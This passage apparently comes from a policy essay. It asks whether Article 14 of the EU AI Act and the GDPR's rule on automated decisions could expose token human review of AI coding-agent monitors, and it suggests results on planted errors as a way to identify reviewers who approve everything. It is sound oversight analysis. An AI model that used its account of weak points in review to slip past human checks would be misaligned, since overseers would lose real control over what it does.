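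None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. A monitor of coding agents may not count as high-risk.

Checking compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not reveal human review that changes nothing. The article mainly concerns what the system enables reviewers to do, and it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and its reviewers could still approve everything. A regulator could argue that such a system isn't "effectively overseen", but would need evidence about the reviewers' decisions to prove that.

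The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing someone a loan. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that a company can't avoid the restriction by having someone routinely apply the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

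This test describes nominal review almost exactly, but it covers only decisions about people, so it wouldn't apply to most verdicts on an agent's commands. It also includes no method for recognising a token reviewer. A regulator could not tell the discerning reviewer from the random one from overturn rates alone. Results on planted errors would distinguish them, but neither Article 14 nor the GDPR expressly requires a company to collect those results.
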